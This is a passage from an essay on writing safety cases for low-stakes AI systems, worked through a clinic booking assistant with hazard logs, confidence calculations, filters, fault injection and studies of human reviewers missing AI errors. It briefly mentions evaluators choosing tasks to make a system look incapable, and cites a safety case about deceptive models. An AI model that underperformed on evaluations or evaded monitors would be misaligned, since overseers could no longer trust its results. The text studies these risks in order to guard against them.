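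| Rate claim: through these hazards, a wrong draft leads to serious harm at most 0.01 times a year | Harm requires a wrong draft, a failure of the barriers and a patient who comes to harm as a result | Measured rates for each of these events, combined in a calculation | After months of good drafts, the receptionist approves them without reading the messages |
| Withdrawal claim: the clinic will withdraw the low-stakes claim if conditions change | A named person will notice a relevant change and can stop the assistant | A list of changes to watch for, records of monitoring, and a rehearsal of switching the assistant off | The person with the authority to stop the assistant has a strong reason to keep it running |

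The four sub-claims are enough only if wrong drafts are the only way the assistant can cause serious harm. This condition is the decomposition's side-claim, and it needs support too. The developer has to show, for instance, that another analysis covers deliberate misuse and that messages still reach the receptionist when the assistant is not working.

The rate claim covers only the hazards in the log, though it will probably attract the most attention because it contains a number. If nobody has thought of the cancelled blood test, the calculation can be correct and still omit the hazard that eventually injures someone. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, since nobody can be sure of having listed every way a general-purpose system might do harm. The clinic's hazards are easier to list because its assistant has only one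 job. The hazard claim is still the hardest of the four to support, because evidence can show that people searched carefully but not that they found every hazard.

Answering a defeater may mean changing the system. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. The clinic's developer could contract for a fixed version and program the assistant to stop drafting whenever the version identifier changes. This answers the defeater to the scope claim, as long as the identifier is reliable. The developer should keep the defeater in the case beside its answer, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how it was addressed.

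### What other templates add

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability claim, namely that an AI system cannot increase cyber risk unacceptably even without safeguards. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and conventional attacks into "risk models" that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the AI helps someone with no technical training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. To test for this risk, they substitute proxy tasks in which the AI has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer sets the pass mark by estimating how people at different skill levels would score. Another part of the argument tree covers whether the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the AI's abilities.

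Like Goemans and colleagues, the clinic's developer can attach a side-claim about completeness to almost every decomposition, although they leave several of theirs as unsupported assumptions. The developer can also use their defeaters, one of which is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly, making it look incapable. At the clinic, the same pressure would push evaluators towards messages that the assistant handles well.

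Part of the cyber argument does not carry over to the clinic. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because a system that fails on those is unlikely to manage harder ones. Testing only easy messages would not be enough for the clinic, because an assistant that recognises "chest pain" may still miss "a tight feeling since last night". The template also has no numerical limit on risk, because Goemans and colleagues believe nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI. The clinic can try to set one because its assistant does a single job and its staff can count the messages.

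The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), which Habli and colleagues developed at the University of York, starts further from the model, with a top module that makes an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below that is a safety argument for the whole system, including the people who work with it, followed by arguments about the AI models inside it. The tree is drawn in GSN, with marks where a separate "confidence argument" explains why readers should believe a step. One of these marks is beside the list of hazards.

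One of their examples is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. The obvious hazard is a missed fire, so the safety requirements include detecting 95% of active fires and informing the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. A second hazard is that a false alarm sends fire crews to the wrong place when a real fire needs them, so another requirement limits false alarms to the rate of the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. The clinic's tree also needs a limit on false alarms. If the developer made the assistant so cautious that it marked a third of all messages as urgent, the nurse could take hours to reach the patient with chest pain.

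The ethical module reveals a weakness in the clinic's single figure of 0.01, which limits only the average risk. Suppose most patients get quicker replies, while those who write in a second language face nearly all the risk of a missed symptom. The average could still be within the limit. The BIG argument would require the developer to justify this distribution of benefit and risk or change it. It also includes a branch on what happens outside the system's intended conditions. The clinic could cover this by sending any message in an untested language to the receptionist without a draft.

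Habli and colleagues also insist on studying how people really work before automating anything. In intensive care, the rules require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency doctors sometimes tell the nurse to go ahead, then write the prescription afterwards. A system that blocked the drug until there was a written prescription would prevent an adjustment that protects patients. A receptionist who telephones anyone who "sounds worried" is making a similar adjustment, which the developer will not find in the clinic's written procedures.

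Lee and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into four reusable patterns. These cover hazards found only through testing, systems with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. When there is no agreed right answer, the developer claims that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one.

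They tried this on government tenders, where two officials normally score each bid, and replaced one official with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the model, both under the 5% limit. This only weakly supports the claim that the new process is as safe and fair as the old one. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Consistent scores can also be wrong, for example if the human and the model are both biased against small firms.

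The clinic could make a similar claim, that the receptionist and the assistant together miss no more urgent messages than the receptionist used to miss alone. An advantage of this claim is that it doesn't require the new system to be perfect, which nobody required of the old one. But the clinic would first have to find out how many urgent messages the receptionist used to miss. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often name a baseline without establishing how safe it is. Many cases also don't state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is, and at most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release. The CSIRO templates require developers to provide all this information, which would be the method's main benefit to a small developer with no safety engineer.

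### Paper safety

A safety case with a complete tree can still be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that this can happen when people adopt the document without the habits of thought behind it.

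Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Her remedy was to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The danger of bias may be greater for a low-stakes system than for an aircraft, because it is even easier to assume a system is safe when "it only books appointments" than when it has been flying for thirty years.

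Critics, including Leveson, have also pointed out that there is little solid evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues accept this but reply that practitioners mostly consider them effective and that better evidence is hard to obtain. The opinion of people who write safety cases for a living is only modest support. A written argument will probably expose some mistakes that people would otherwise miss, but nobody has measured how many.

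Feakins and colleagues accept the method but object to how AI researchers have used it, mainly because safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. Safety cases for AI tend to rely on evaluators finding nothing wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of service, with a log of each hazard and what the developer did about it. Their own example, about deceptive models and dangerous weapons, has separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

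The clinic's developer can follow this advice only in part. A small company that rents a language model cannot influence or even examine how the supplier trained it. But the company can record its own choices, such as why it limited the assistant to writing drafts and which alternatives it rejected. These choices probably matter more to patients than the model's training, since they determine what a bad draft can lead to.

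Feakins and colleagues make a more technical criticism, that the cyber template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", with no argument connecting the two. They are right. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. These suggest that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack, which is a much weaker claim than that no such attack will occur.

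The withdrawal claim in the clinic's tree could easily have the same fault, because it is about what the clinic will do and a monitoring plan shows only what the clinic intends. Goemans and colleagues list the strong incentives against shutting a system down as a defeater. The table therefore includes a rehearsal and names a person with the authority to act. Even with those, it would be more accurate to claim only that the clinic has made withdrawal likely.

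Some critics would give up safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's advice would also work badly for the clinic, because without a claim to test, a developer would not know that the cancelled blood test was worth investigating and would probably instead collect more figures on how often the assistant gets the date right.

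### Arguing against the case

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Leveson about the danger, calling complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in this kind of work. Much of their method, Assurance 2.0, is meant to counter them. The people who write the case must look for defeaters at every point in the tree, and before the case is finished they must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, or ask someone to write a counter-case arguing that it is unsafe.

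They treat evidence with the same suspicion. The test of a piece of evidence is how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and one standard measure is the logarithm of this ratio:

strength of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a safe assistant would pass a test of plainly worded messages 99% of the time, and a dangerous one 90% of the time. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from a safe assistant, so a reviewer who started at even odds should be about 52% sure that the assistant is safe. On a test of vaguely worded emergencies, the pass rates might be 80% and 10%. A pass would then be eight times as likely from a safe assistant, and the same reviewer should be about 89% sure. The harder test gives much stronger evidence, but a developer with a release deadline would be tempted to run the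 easier one.

A system's developers are badly placed to do all this alone. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. They also suggest deciding which defeaters to examine first by considering how likely each one is to be true, how much it would damage the argument and overall confidence, and how much work it would take to resolve. At the clinic, the defeater about cancelled blood tests would rank near the top because it is plausible, it could lead to injury, and a nurse could check it in an afternoon by reading old messages.

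None of this guarantees an honest case. Developers can fill the tree with defeaters they already know how to answer, and an outside reviewer they pay may hesitate to press the awkward ones. A critic helps most when the developer does not choose the questions and the person who makes the final decision sees both the criticism and the reply. The clinic could ask a nurse from another practice to spend half a day trying to write a message that would get a patient hurt, and then report to the practice manager.

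The effort should be in proportion to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), notes that several engineering standards grade systems by the level of assurance they need, and calls for cases that are easier and cheaper to write at the lower grades. Their later work allows less evidence for such systems but still insists on sound logic. This is sensible, but a developer may then argue in a circle, claiming that a short case is enough because the system is low-stakes, when the case is supposed to establish that. Developers can avoid this by setting the effort according to the worst thing that could happen if every barrier failed. For the booking assistant that is a death, so the argument about urgent messages needs care, while a few lines are enough for wrong dates.

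### Putting a number on confidence

The clinic's safety case claims that serious harm occurs at most 0.01 times a year. That limit is easy to confuse with confidence, which is the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to trust in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days have been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can have 95% confidence in such a forecast, and that figure describes the forecaster's method rather than the weather.

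The simplest way to calculate confidence in a whole argument is to multiply. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, each has a 95% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the result is:

0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten claims are independent and each is held with 95% confidence, confidence that all ten are true is only about 60%. But the claims may not be independent, since the same careless tester may have produced the evidence for several of them. A more cautious method adds up the ten doubts of 5% to get 50%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 50%. It rises to 95% in the most favourable case, where all ten claims are true or false together.

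If the clinic's four sub-claims were independent and each had 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case would be about 81%. For the whole to reach 95%, each would need nearly 99%. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem when they applied both methods to a small part of the cyber template. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the overall figure to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims that depend on judgements about the future.

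Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. The result falls with every layer of the tree and depends very little on the content of the argument. If two sub-claims cover different hazards, the developer needs both, but if they are separate reasons to believe the same thing, the second should increase confidence. Suppose the clinic's staff and a review of old messages each have a 90% chance of revealing a particular hazard. Multiplying the two gives 81%, which is lower than the chance for either search alone. But if the searches are independent, the chance that both miss the hazard is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the chance of finding it is 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas for different relations between sub-claims. The calculation still depends on how independent the searches are, and the chance would be lower than 99%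 if the same tired nurse did both.

The most thorough criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve proposals, most of which used either networks of conditional probabilities or a theory of evidence that represents uncertainty separately from disbelief. Proponents had usually supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then looked for similar arguments for which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

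Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method is not open to these counterexamples. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and this contributed to a major strategic failure. For numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers preferred a reassuring risk estimate to their engineers' specific concerns about seals in cold weather. Their defence is fair but incomplete, because a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give wrong answers. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and worked examples cannot replace those.

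Another difficulty is that most of the inputs are opinions. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these more consistent by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. This procedure is easier for others to repeat and inspect than asking a few colleagues, but it may produce the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures very hard to obtain, and thought much of the benefit of the exercise was that it improved the safety case.

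The clinic can get that benefit without treating the total as a pass mark. Suppose its reviewers are 99% sure of the scope claim, 95% sure of the rate claim, 90% sure of the withdrawal claim and 75% sure that the hazard log is complete. Confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 75%, however the doubts are related. Running more test messages for another week would strengthen only the rate claim. The developer would do better to spend that week with the nurses, reading old messages for hazards missing from the log.

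## How can a developer show that a wrong output does no serious harm?

The strongest support for the rate claim is to assume that the AI system gets every output wrong and then trace what follows. If the result is never worse than a nuisance, nobody needs to know how often the system errs. For any one hazard, the rate of serious harm is the product of four numbers:

serious harms per year = dangerous inputs per year × share the system gets wrong × share of those errors that pass every barrier × share of those that do serious harm

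The assume-failure argument sets the probability of a wrong output to 1, so it doesn't depend on the model's actual error rate. Developers find that rate hard to estimate, and it can change suddenly when a supplier updates the model.

The developer has to assume that every draft the clinic's assistant writes is fluent, polite and as harmful as a mistake on that message could be. Assuming that it answers every message with gibberish is not enough, because the receptionist would then stop using it within the hour and no patient would come to harm.

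Most of the clinic's messages pass this test, because a wrong date in every draft would still injure nobody, but messages about urgent symptoms fail it. The developer can therefore use the test to sort the hazard log. Hazards that would be harmless even if every output were wrong need no further evidence about the model, so the developer can spend the time on the rest.

### How safety standards use the assumption

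IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, puts software in class A if it could cause no injury, class B if the worst injury it could cause is not serious, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, a manufacturer choosing the class must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. BSI's *Medical device software*, a risk management guide from the British standards body, explains that software does not wear out and fail at random as a machine part does, and that the probability of a dangerous fault is very hard to estimate, so manufacturers mostly have to judge these risks by severity alone.

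Only barriers outside the software can lower the class. The Johner Institute's examples include a motor that cannot physically turn too fast, a second program on its own hardware, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. A component that monitors another component in the same software system may reduce the risk but does not change the class. If the clinic's assistant were a medical device, a filter built into the same program would not lower its class.

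The assumption applies only to the choice of class. Some auditors applied it more widely because of the wording of the 2006 edition, but a 2015 amendment made the limit explicit. Manufacturers may use realistic probabilities when they estimate the risk itself. The Johner Institute argues that they have to, because otherwise the risk from a stand-alone program, which has no hardware to contain its errors, would rarely be acceptable. The 2015 text is still current, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition might not appear until 2029.

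DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets five levels according to what a failure would do to the aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) reports that developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at Level D, where the effects are minor. Level E software has no effect on safety and is exempt from the objectives, but its developer must still justify the classification to the certification authority. Similarly, the developer of a low-stakes AI system has to prove much more about the consequences of a wrong output than about the software itself. Level E is a stricter label than "low-stakes", though, because it allows no effect on safety.

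ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a comparable class called "quality management" (QM). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could control it. The rating does not include the probability that the software fails. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that an element rated QM does not require safety management. The class remains in the 2018 edition.

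The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, takes a less drastic approach. Under its standard, IEC 61511, engineers may count an ordinary control system as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most, however good its record, unless they have built it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. Under the more general IEC standard behind it, engineers should preferably also keep protection systems separate from the equipment's normal controls, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016). By analogy, a developer who had measured an error rate of 2% on urgent messages could claim a rate no lower than 10%.

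The medical, aviation and automotive standards use the assumption to decide how much care a piece of software needs. A safety case can also use it in arguing that harm is rare. The barriers must then provide all the protection, so the developer needs to know exactly which errors they have to stop.

### Following an error to the patient

Developers can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what harm a wrong output could do. Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, then trace the effects of each failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method to AI by adding failures such as unsupported statements, excessive permissions and outdated memory.

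The analysis starts with a list of components. Johner Institute's *Risk analysis for software* recommends asking, for at least every top-level component, what happens if it receives a wrong input or passes on a wrong output. At the clinic, the components are the web form, the calendar, the language model, the screen that shows the draft and the list of messages for the nurse. Treating them as a single component called "the assistant" would hide the connections between them, where many failures begin.

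The developer then lists the failure modes of each component. For the model, three broad types are a useful start: no output, incomplete output, and incorrect output. The last two are hard to notice with language models, because a flawed reply can be as well written as a correct one. For each failure, the developer records the worst result if no barrier works, and only then considers what might catch it.

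| Failure | Example at the clinic | Worst result if nothing stops it | Why people may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | The model times out and produces no draft | A long delay, if the message also disappears from the receptionist's list | An empty screen looks like a quiet morning |
| Omission | The draft confirms a new date and ignores "the wound smells odd" | An untreated infection | Everything in the draft is correct |
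| Plausible error | The draft tells a patient that breakfast before an operation is fine | The patient inhales food under anaesthetic | The reply is friendly and confident |
| Error on a rare input | The assistant treats "I've come over all funny again, is Friday free?" as routine | An untreated stroke | Few test messages are worded like this |
| Sound reply from bad data | The calendar still lists a clinic that closed last month | A wasted journey, or a missed treatment | Each component did its job |

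The last row resembles an example from Pan and colleagues, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

Rare inputs need disproportionate attention. Of the 500,000 messages the clinic receives in a year, 1,000 mention urgent symptoms. An assistant that got only those 1,000 wrong would still be right 99.8% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless as evidence about this hazard, and the developer has to examine the urgent messages separately.

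FMEA usually traces one failure at a time, so it can overlook combinations of failures. *Safety* recommends also working backwards from the harm to its possible causes. The clinic's analysts might start with a patient who has a heart attack and hears nothing for a day, and ask how this could happen. The assistant may have misread the message. The nurse's list may also have been full of false alarms, or someone may have switched off the filter during an update and forgotten to switch it back on. An analysis that started with the model could miss the last two causes.

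### Causing errors on purpose

The analysis is a set of predictions about what an error would lead to. Fault injection tests these predictions by deliberately putting errors into the system. Pan and colleagues list crashes, omissions and wrong values as the kinds of fault to inject into AI agents. They also cite experiments that disrupted the web traffic between an agent and the services it uses. In those experiments, the agent's reliability depended on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

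The clinic's developer could proceed as follows:

1. Make a copy of the whole system, with invented patients, and insert a small program that can replace the model's output.
2. Feed in a mixture of routine and urgent messages, and replace some drafts with nothing, some with a reply that leaves out the symptom, and some with a fluent offer of next Thursday.
3. Disable the barriers one at a time by switching off the filter, freezing the calendar or filling the nurse's list.
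4. Record which barrier stopped each fault, how long it took, and whether a real patient would have received the reply.

Fault injection is much faster than waiting for mistakes. If the assistant treats 2% of the year's 1,000 urgent messages as routine, it makes 20 such errors, and the developer would need five years to test the barriers on a hundred of them. Fault injection can produce a hundred in an afternoon. *Safety* suggests also injecting wrong predictions into live products, so that their developers never rely on the model being right. The clinic could do this with wrong dates if someone corrects them before they go out, but not with real patients' urgent messages.

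Like test messages that name symptoms too plainly, injected errors may be too easy to catch. The best source of faults is therefore the messages that the assistant got wrong in testing.

### Technical barriers and the evidence for them

Limits on permissions are the easiest barrier to test, because they do not depend on anyone interpreting language. Pan and colleagues advise developers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The clinic's assistant can read the calendar and write drafts. To test the limit, an engineer logs in with the assistant's credentials and tries to send a message, move an appointment and open an unrelated patient's record. Every attempt should fail. Asking the assistant to do these things would be a weaker test, since a refusal may only mean the model declined on that occasion.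 However, permission limits do little to prevent harm from the words in a draft.

Suppose a later version of the assistant is allowed to cancel appointments by itself. The clinic could make cancellations reversible by holding each slot for two days before giving it to someone else. Staff have to notice a mistake before they can undo it, so the developer needs more evidence than the existence of an undo button. It needs records of rehearsals in which staff found and restored wrongly cancelled appointments, including how many they restored in time. Even then, restoring an appointment does not reverse every effect of the cancellation, such as the hours a patient went without treatment.

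A delay such as the two-day hold protects patients only if people usually find the error before the delay ends, so the relevant evidence is how long they take to find errors compared with the length of the delay. If staff typically take a day to notice wrong cancellations, they will catch most of them during a two-day hold and almost none during a one-hour hold. Delaying the reply to an urgent message would do harm, however, because the patient is waiting for help. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in aircraft, where adding a fire suppression system to an electronics bay creates new hazards that the engineers must then analyse.

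An output check examines each draft before the receptionist sees it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such a check when a result is hard to produce but easier to verify. A few lines of code can confirm that the slot in a draft exists, is free and belongs to the right doctor. The developer can test the check by feeding it wrong drafts and counting how many it stops. But the most dangerous draft offers the right patient a real, free slot, so it passes. To stop it, the check would have to judge from the patient's message how urgent the case is, which is as hard as the task that the assistant got wrong.

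An input filter makes that judgement earlier. It reads each message before the assistant does and sends the urgent ones to a nurse. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe a comparable design for machinery, in which a monitor takes control away from an AI system and returns it to older, trusted control software. They list three claims that the developer must support, and each has a counterpart at the clinic:

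- The monitor must act before the system becomes unsafe. The filter therefore has to recognise urgent messages, including vague ones, before the assistant drafts a reply. The evidence is the share it catches in a large set of old messages that clinicians have labelled.
- The trusted software must be able to keep the system safe once it has control. The nurse therefore has to answer in time, including at lunch and on Friday evenings. The evidence is a record of response times.
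- Neither the AI system nor the monitor may cause the trusted software to fail. At the clinic, the main danger is that false alarms swamp the nurse.

The third claim can fail even if the filter seems accurate. If the filter wrongly diverts 1% of the 499,000 routine messages, the nurse receives about 14 false alarms a day, which may be manageable. At 10%, the nurse receives about 137 a day, enough to delay answers to real emergencies. The developer should report the false alarms together with the share of urgent messages caught, because a filter could catch every emergency by diverting every message.

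The filter must also fail safely. The clinic's system should stop drafting replies when the filter is not running, just as railway signals turn to "stop" when the equipment detects a fault. The developer can test this in a minute by switching the filter off.

### Working out the clinic's figures

Without a filter, the assistant treats 2% of the 1,000 urgent messages as routine, which makes 20 a year. The receptionist misses 30% of those, leaving six patients whose care is delayed. The clinic's doctors estimate that one such delay in ten does serious harm:

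1,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.6 serious harms a year

That is 60 times the limit of 0.01 that the clinic agreed to tolerate. The developer therefore adds a filter, and tests show that it diverts 99% of urgent messages to the nurse. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the messages that the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong, the filter reduces the harm a hundredfold:

0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 serious harms a year

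This is within the limit, but the calculation depends on the filter and the assistant failing independently, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. A message such as "a tight feeling since last night" may get past both because it names no symptom that either detects. This is a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail for the same reason, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied.

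Suppose the developer runs the filter on messages that the assistant got wrong, and finds that it misses 10% of them. The result is ten times worse:

0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 serious harms a year

This is six times the limit, although the filter still catches 99% of urgent messages overall. The filter misses ten urgent messages a year in both calculations. If the failures are independent, the assistant also misreads one of these missed messages about once every five years. In the second calculation, it misreads two a year.

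To meet the limit, the filter may miss at most one in 60 (about 1.7%) of the messages that the assistant misses. This miss rate is the figure that matters most, and a developer who reports only the 99% leaves it out. The only direct way to measure it is to test the filter on the assistant's mistakes.

### Where shared failures come from

Difficult wording can make the filter and the assistant fail together, and so can using the same language model for both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave misleading results. Two different models may still have learned from similar text, and a developer who tests both with the same messages can overlook the same weakness in each. A single server outage or faulty update can also disable both programs.

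Developers can reduce these links by making the safeguards work differently from one another. The clinic's form could ask every patient, "Do you have chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness?", and send anyone who ticks "yes" to the nurse. This check relies on the patient's answer rather than on how a program interprets the message, so it may catch some people whose symptoms both the filter and the assistant miss because of the wording. It will not catch a patient who does not think of a tight feeling as chest pain.

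Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a backup built in a different way makes a system more reliable. But they warn that the benefit is very hard to measure, and that developers cannot assume the failures are independent. The clinic's developer should therefore claim only the joint failure rate that testing supports, and should not call the filter "independent" just because another company supplies it.

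### Assuming that the assistant always fails

The assume-failure argument avoids the question of how the assistant's errors overlap with the filter's. If the assistant treats every urgent message as routine, all ten of the messages that get past the filter go to the receptionist with a dangerous draft:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.3 serious harms a year

This is 30 times the limit. It is also the worst case, however much the errors of the filter and the assistant overlap, because only ten urgent messages a year get past the filter and the assistant can at most mishandle all ten. If the developer assumes that the assistant mishandles every urgent message it receives, the filter can miss at most one urgent message in 3,000, or one every three years, to meet the limit. That would be a very demanding standard for a program that interprets free text.

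| Assumptions | Serious harms a year | Compared with the limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter; the assistant misses 2% | 0.6 | 60 times the limit |
| The filter misses 1%, independently of the assistant | 0.006 | Within the limit |
| The same, but the assistant gets credit only for a 10% error rate, as under IEC 61511's cap | 0.03 | 3 times the limit |
| The filter misses 10% of the messages that the assistant misses | 0.06 | 6 times the limit |
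| The filter misses 1% and the assistant is always wrong | 0.3 | 30 times the limit |
| Patients cannot enter free text | 0 from this hazard | Within the limit |

Only one of the designs that keep free text meets the limit, and it does so under the least credible assumption. The limit of 0.01 covers all the clinic's hazards together, so this design's 0.006 leaves only 0.004 for cancelled blood tests and the other hazards in the log. If one delay in five did serious harm, rather than one in ten, the 0.006 would become 0.012 and exceed the limit by itself.

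Every figure above zero also depends on the receptionist catching 70% of the dangerous drafts. If the receptionist caught none, an assistant that was always wrong would lead to one serious harm a year instead of 0.3. Vague messages may mislead the receptionist too, and whether people reliably catch such errors is a separate question.

Removing free text removes the hazard, because patients would choose "book", "move" or "cancel" and pick a time from a list, so the assistant would have no description of symptoms to misread. The clinic could keep a comment box if everything typed there went to a member of staff and not to the assistant. Staff would then have to read the comments without a draft to help them, and a language model would have little left to do. A patient with chest pain might also pick next Thursday from the list without mentioning the pain to anyone, so the form would have to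 say clearly when to call an ambulance. That risk is a new entry for the hazard log, but the booking form would create it even without any AI.

### Does the assumption rule out useful systems?

One objection is that assuming total failure is too pessimistic. The assistant handles 98% of urgent messages correctly, but the developer has to assume it handles none correctly. A developer who applied this test to every product might reject many that do much more good than harm, and would have no safety reason to improve the model.

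Winther and Fredriksen argue almost the opposite, that the demand for safe AI is what limits what AI can do. Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical software, so a developer who must prove that the AI itself is safe has to use simpler techniques, control how the model learns, or discard any output that breaks fixed rules. If something else keeps the system safe, the developer can use the most capable model available and even let it keep learning in use.

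A car's adaptive cruise control, for example, can use AI to give a smoother ride, because a separate collision avoidance system keeps the car from hitting anything. That system can work with radar and simple rules. If the AI behaves strangely, the safety system will intervene too often, which makes the car less reliable and annoying to drive, but not dangerous.

This answer works well for machines whose dangerous states are easy to measure. Winther and Fredriksen write about physical systems and leave out how people interact with AI. A radar can measure the distance to the next car, but no simple sensor can measure how urgent a patient's message is. The clinic's filter has to interpret the same words as the assistant, so it is a much less certain barrier than the car's radar. Assuming total failure is therefore much more demanding when the danger lies in the meaning of a text than when simple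 equipment can detect it.

The objection is right that the assumption should not decide every case by itself. IEC 62304 uses it to set the safety class and then allows realistic probabilities, and the developer of a low-stakes system can work in the same order. For wrong dates, the booking assistant passes even if it gets every date wrong, so the developer needs no error rate. For urgent messages it fails, so the developer can either keep free text away from the assistant or rely on it being right most of the time. Relying on it may be reasonable, but the safety case is then partly a claim about reliability, and the developer needs evidence for the 2% as well as for the barriers.

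## Can people be counted on to catch wrong outputs?

The clinic's figures are based on the assumption that the receptionist misses 30% of the dangerous drafts. In several recent experiments, people who checked AI output missed more than half of the errors, often while feeling sure of their work. The main reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A developer can still count a human check as a barrier, but only at a measured miss rate.

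### How many errors people miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent and six tasks each. By design, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects (61%) in the code, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task but 8% in another.

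Doctors can also be misled by wrong outputs, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. This may understate the danger for the receptionist, who sees every draft, because only about 70%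 of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

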